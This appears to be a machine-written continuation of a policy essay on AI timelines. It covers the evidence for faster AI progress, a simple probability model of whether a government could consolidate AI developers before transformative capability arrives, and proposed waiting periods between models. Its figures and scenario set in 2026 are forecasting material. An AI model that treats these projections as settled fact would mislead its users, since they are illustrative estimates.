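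Anthropic's faster progress may have a less dramatic explanation than AI agents speeding up its research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's page of short posts begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off benefit from the same training method, in which case its pace might stay at the new level and not keep rising.

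OpenAI's figures on pretraining loss suggest a much sharper acceleration. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models tested on the same sample of the company's code. Its measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast.

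A sevenfold acceleration in loss improvement doesn't mean that transformative AI will arrive seven times sooner. gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then got two years of improvements at once. If so, the improvement should soon slow. Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Two broader indices of capability show no matching break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this gap, that models differ in how well they use long outputs, such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could then predict text much better without gaining as much on tasks that need a long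 answer.

So the loss data add only a little to the case for a 2027 date, but the record of past forecasts adds more. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Even Todd, who is more bullish than most, predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and AI reached 94% by September. In late 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

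Company leaders, by contrast, predicted progress slightly too early. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months. By that rule, an event forecast to be one year away would arrive in one to three years. It is a stretch to apply the rule to the AI Futures Project, since Todd was scoring chief executives, but the group's own scenario, *AI 2027*, has also been a little too fast, with events moving at 70 to 90% of the speed it described.

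The group's forecasts have also been unstable. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, they made those dates much earlier. Even the most aggressive version of their August model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by November as much as METR's study implied. Since they were surprised so quickly, they could be surprised again, this time by slower progress than they expect.

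Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but calls a runaway acceleration afterwards "far from inevitable" because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit how much the automated researchers achieve. Such a limit would give a government more time between the automation of AI research and superintelligence, but not before the automation.

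### A simple model of the race

The following model is an original illustration, not a forecast from any of these sources. It assumes that triggers and transformative capability arrive at steady rates of λ and μ per year, respectively, and that consolidation takes L years after a trigger. A trigger is an event that actually leads to a takeover, so none of the 2026 incidents counts.

The government can finish first only if the trigger comes before transformative capability. In any short period, the chance of a trigger is proportional to λ and the chance of transformative capability to μ, so the trigger comes first with probability λ/(λ+μ).

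Transformative capability then has to stay away for another L years. Under a steady rate, the time that has already passed makes no difference, and the chance of getting through L more years is e^(−μL). Multiplying the two gives the chance of finishing in time:

P = λ/(λ+μ) × e^(−μL)

If λ is 0.2, the chance of a trigger in any one year is about 18%. If there is also an even chance of transformative capability within three years, μ is 0.693 ÷ 3, or 0.231, and the trigger comes first 46% of the time (0.2 ÷ 0.431). If consolidation then takes six months, there is an 89% chance that transformative capability does not arrive during that time. The chance that the government finishes first is therefore about 41% (0.46 × 0.89).

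| Median time to transformative capability | L = 0 | L = 6 months | L = 1 year | L = 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 22% | 16% | 11% | 6% |
| 3 years | 46% | 41% | 37% | 29% |
| 10 years | 74% | 72% | 69% | 65% |

The one-year row roughly matches the AI Futures Project's view, and the three-year row reflects a somewhat slower timeline than ronbodkin's. A government that only wanted to stop a developer's work could get close to the L = 0 column, because an export-control letter takes effect within hours.

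λ is a guess, and probably too high. In 2026 the US government went through at least eight AI incidents and a war without taking over any AI developer. If triggers came a quarter as often (λ = 0.05), the three-year figures would fall to 16% for six months and 11% for two years, and the one-year figures to 5% and 2%.

### Where the model goes wrong

The model assumes that a trigger is as likely this year as in the last year before transformative capability. But triggers should become more common as AI gets stronger, so more of them will come late than the model implies.

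Suppose transformative capability is exactly three years away, and the chance of a trigger is 5% in the first year, 15% in the second and 40% in the third. The chance of a trigger over the three years is 52%. If consolidation takes a year, the government finishes in time only if the trigger comes in the first two years, and the chance of that is 19%. With a constant yearly rate and the same 52% total, it would be 38%. If consolidation takes two years, the trigger has to come in the first year, and the chance of that is 5%, compared with 21% at the constant rate. Rising danger can therefore make a takeover more likely while also causing most takeovers to finish after transformative capability arrives, and the figures in the table are probably too high for this reason alone.

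Officials may also learn of a trigger late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The review was published on 5 November, 16 weeks later. With a median of one year, a 16-week delay reduces the government's chance of finishing in time by about a fifth. The problem may get worse, because the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

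Preparation helps the government, as it did with the mortgage companies in 2008. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a national AI project have an emergency channel from technical staff to its leaders, like the one American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Saving eight hours would hardly matter here, but a rule requiring staff to report a dangerous capability at once could save weeks. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that deciding which capabilities staff must report will take a lot of research. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants Congress to give a board of technical experts the power to approve or refuse each new training run. If officials left all of this until after a trigger, the work would add to L.

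With a one-year median, cutting L from a year to six months raises the government's chance of finishing in time from 11% to 16%. This is a useful gain, but the government would still probably finish late.

AI could help the government move faster too. It could draft orders and contracts in hours, compare the companies' training methods, and adapt one developer's software to another's chips, which would otherwise take engineers months. It couldn't do much to speed up a Supreme Court hearing or a vote in Congress, or to keep researchers who want to leave. The best AI for the job would also belong to the companies the government was taking over, and officials might not trust it to plan the takeover. AI good enough to save the government several months would probably also shorten the time to transformative capability.

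In the model, a takeover also doesn't affect how fast AI improves. But a merger would probably slow the companies involved while a rival elsewhere kept going. If the American developers were six months ahead of China and the merger halved their pace for a year, they would lose six months of progress, which is their whole lead. The world would reach transformative capability only a little later, with China either first or tied. A government might accept that if it merged its companies to prevent a domestic accident, but the merger would be self-defeating if the goal was to beat China.

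### Buying time

Slowing AI development could also let a government finish first. In November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a legally required waiting period before a company uses a much stronger new model to help build the next one. He recommended 60 to 90 days, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic itself adopted only 14 days. During those 14 days, its staff may use the new model for safety and security work but not for research that makes later models more capable, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026).

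Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei considers this a substantial delay because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. With gaps this small, a company that waits alone for 90 days could lose its place to one that doesn't, which is why a legal requirement would matter.

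Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposed waiting period in the AI Futures Project's latest model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Each delay is longer than a single wait, presumably because the rule applies to every new AI model. The delays are still short because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for.

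In the race model, postponing transformative capability by 126 days has the same effect as shortening the takeover by 126 days. With a one-year median, the chance of finishing first rises from 16% to 20% if consolidation takes six months, and from 6% to 7% if it takes two years. These figures probably overstate the benefit of the waiting period, because it would cause a smaller delay to AI that automates white-collar work, an earlier milestone than superintelligence.

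A longer slowdown would give a government a considerably better chance of finishing in time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. With the one-year median and a six-month takeover, one extra year would raise the chance from 16% to 30%, and two would raise it to 43%. Gould and Bostock don't think the current proposals would add nearly that much time.

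The waiting period may be more useful as time for officials to decide. A wait of 60 to 90 days before the new model could speed up work on its successor would give them about as long as they took to respond to Mythos with an executive order. Anthropic's 14 days would be enough for little more than an emergency letter. Neither would be long enough for a merger, unless officials used the time to order a longer halt.

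In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for compulsory testing and for outside evaluators who work inside the companies. Parekh reports that the testers could block a training run as well as a release. These measures could shorten a later takeover, because the evaluators would already know the staff and the systems, as the bank-style examiners did at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The measures would also make a takeover less necessary.

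A slowdown might still lead companies to cooperate. Amodei notes in his September essay that some of the coordination needed to slow the race is legally difficult and would require government support. If officials gave that support through a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, the companies could lawfully agree on limits. They could later use the same kind of agreement to pool their training, though Amodei doesn't propose that.

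China's progress limits how long any American rule can delay transformative capability. Parekh cites Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, which the United States could get only through an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research first and negotiate straight afterwards. Without an agreement, a domestic slowdown can delay the date when someone in the world reaches transformative capability only until the American lead is gone.

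### Which lag matters most

In the model, cutting a month from the decision lag helps as much as cutting a month from the takeover lag or the output lag, but the lags differ in how many months could be cut. Each month of delay reduces the government's remaining chance of finishing in time by about 6% if the median time to transformative capability is one year, and by less than 1% if it is ten years.

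If transformative capability is only a year or so away, the takeover lag matters most for a government that wants a merged project. Officials have shown they can decide within weeks when something alarms them, so the decision lag can't be cut much further, but combining separate companies has usually taken most of a year or longer. Starting from the two-year takeover in the table, cutting L to six months raises the chance of finishing in time from 6% to 16%. Doubling the rate of triggers raises it only to 9%, because most of the extra triggers would still come too late.

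A government that wants a better model than China's also has to allow for the output lag. Adding a year would cut its chance of finishing in time from 16% to 8%, even if the takeover took only six months. The most effective way to reduce this lag might be to leave the leading developer's research team alone and give it other companies' chips, so that it could keep working on the model it had started. That would still be consolidation if the other companies lost the means to train frontier models.

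Over ten years, the length of the takeover matters much less than whether officials ever decide to start one. Shortening the takeover from two years to six months raises the chance of finishing in time from 65% to 72%, while doubling the rate of triggers raises it to 74%. The decision lag also has no natural limit. Even a badly run merger can finish within a year or two, but officials can keep commissioning reviews and accepting voluntary promises for a decade, as they did with airport security before 2001.
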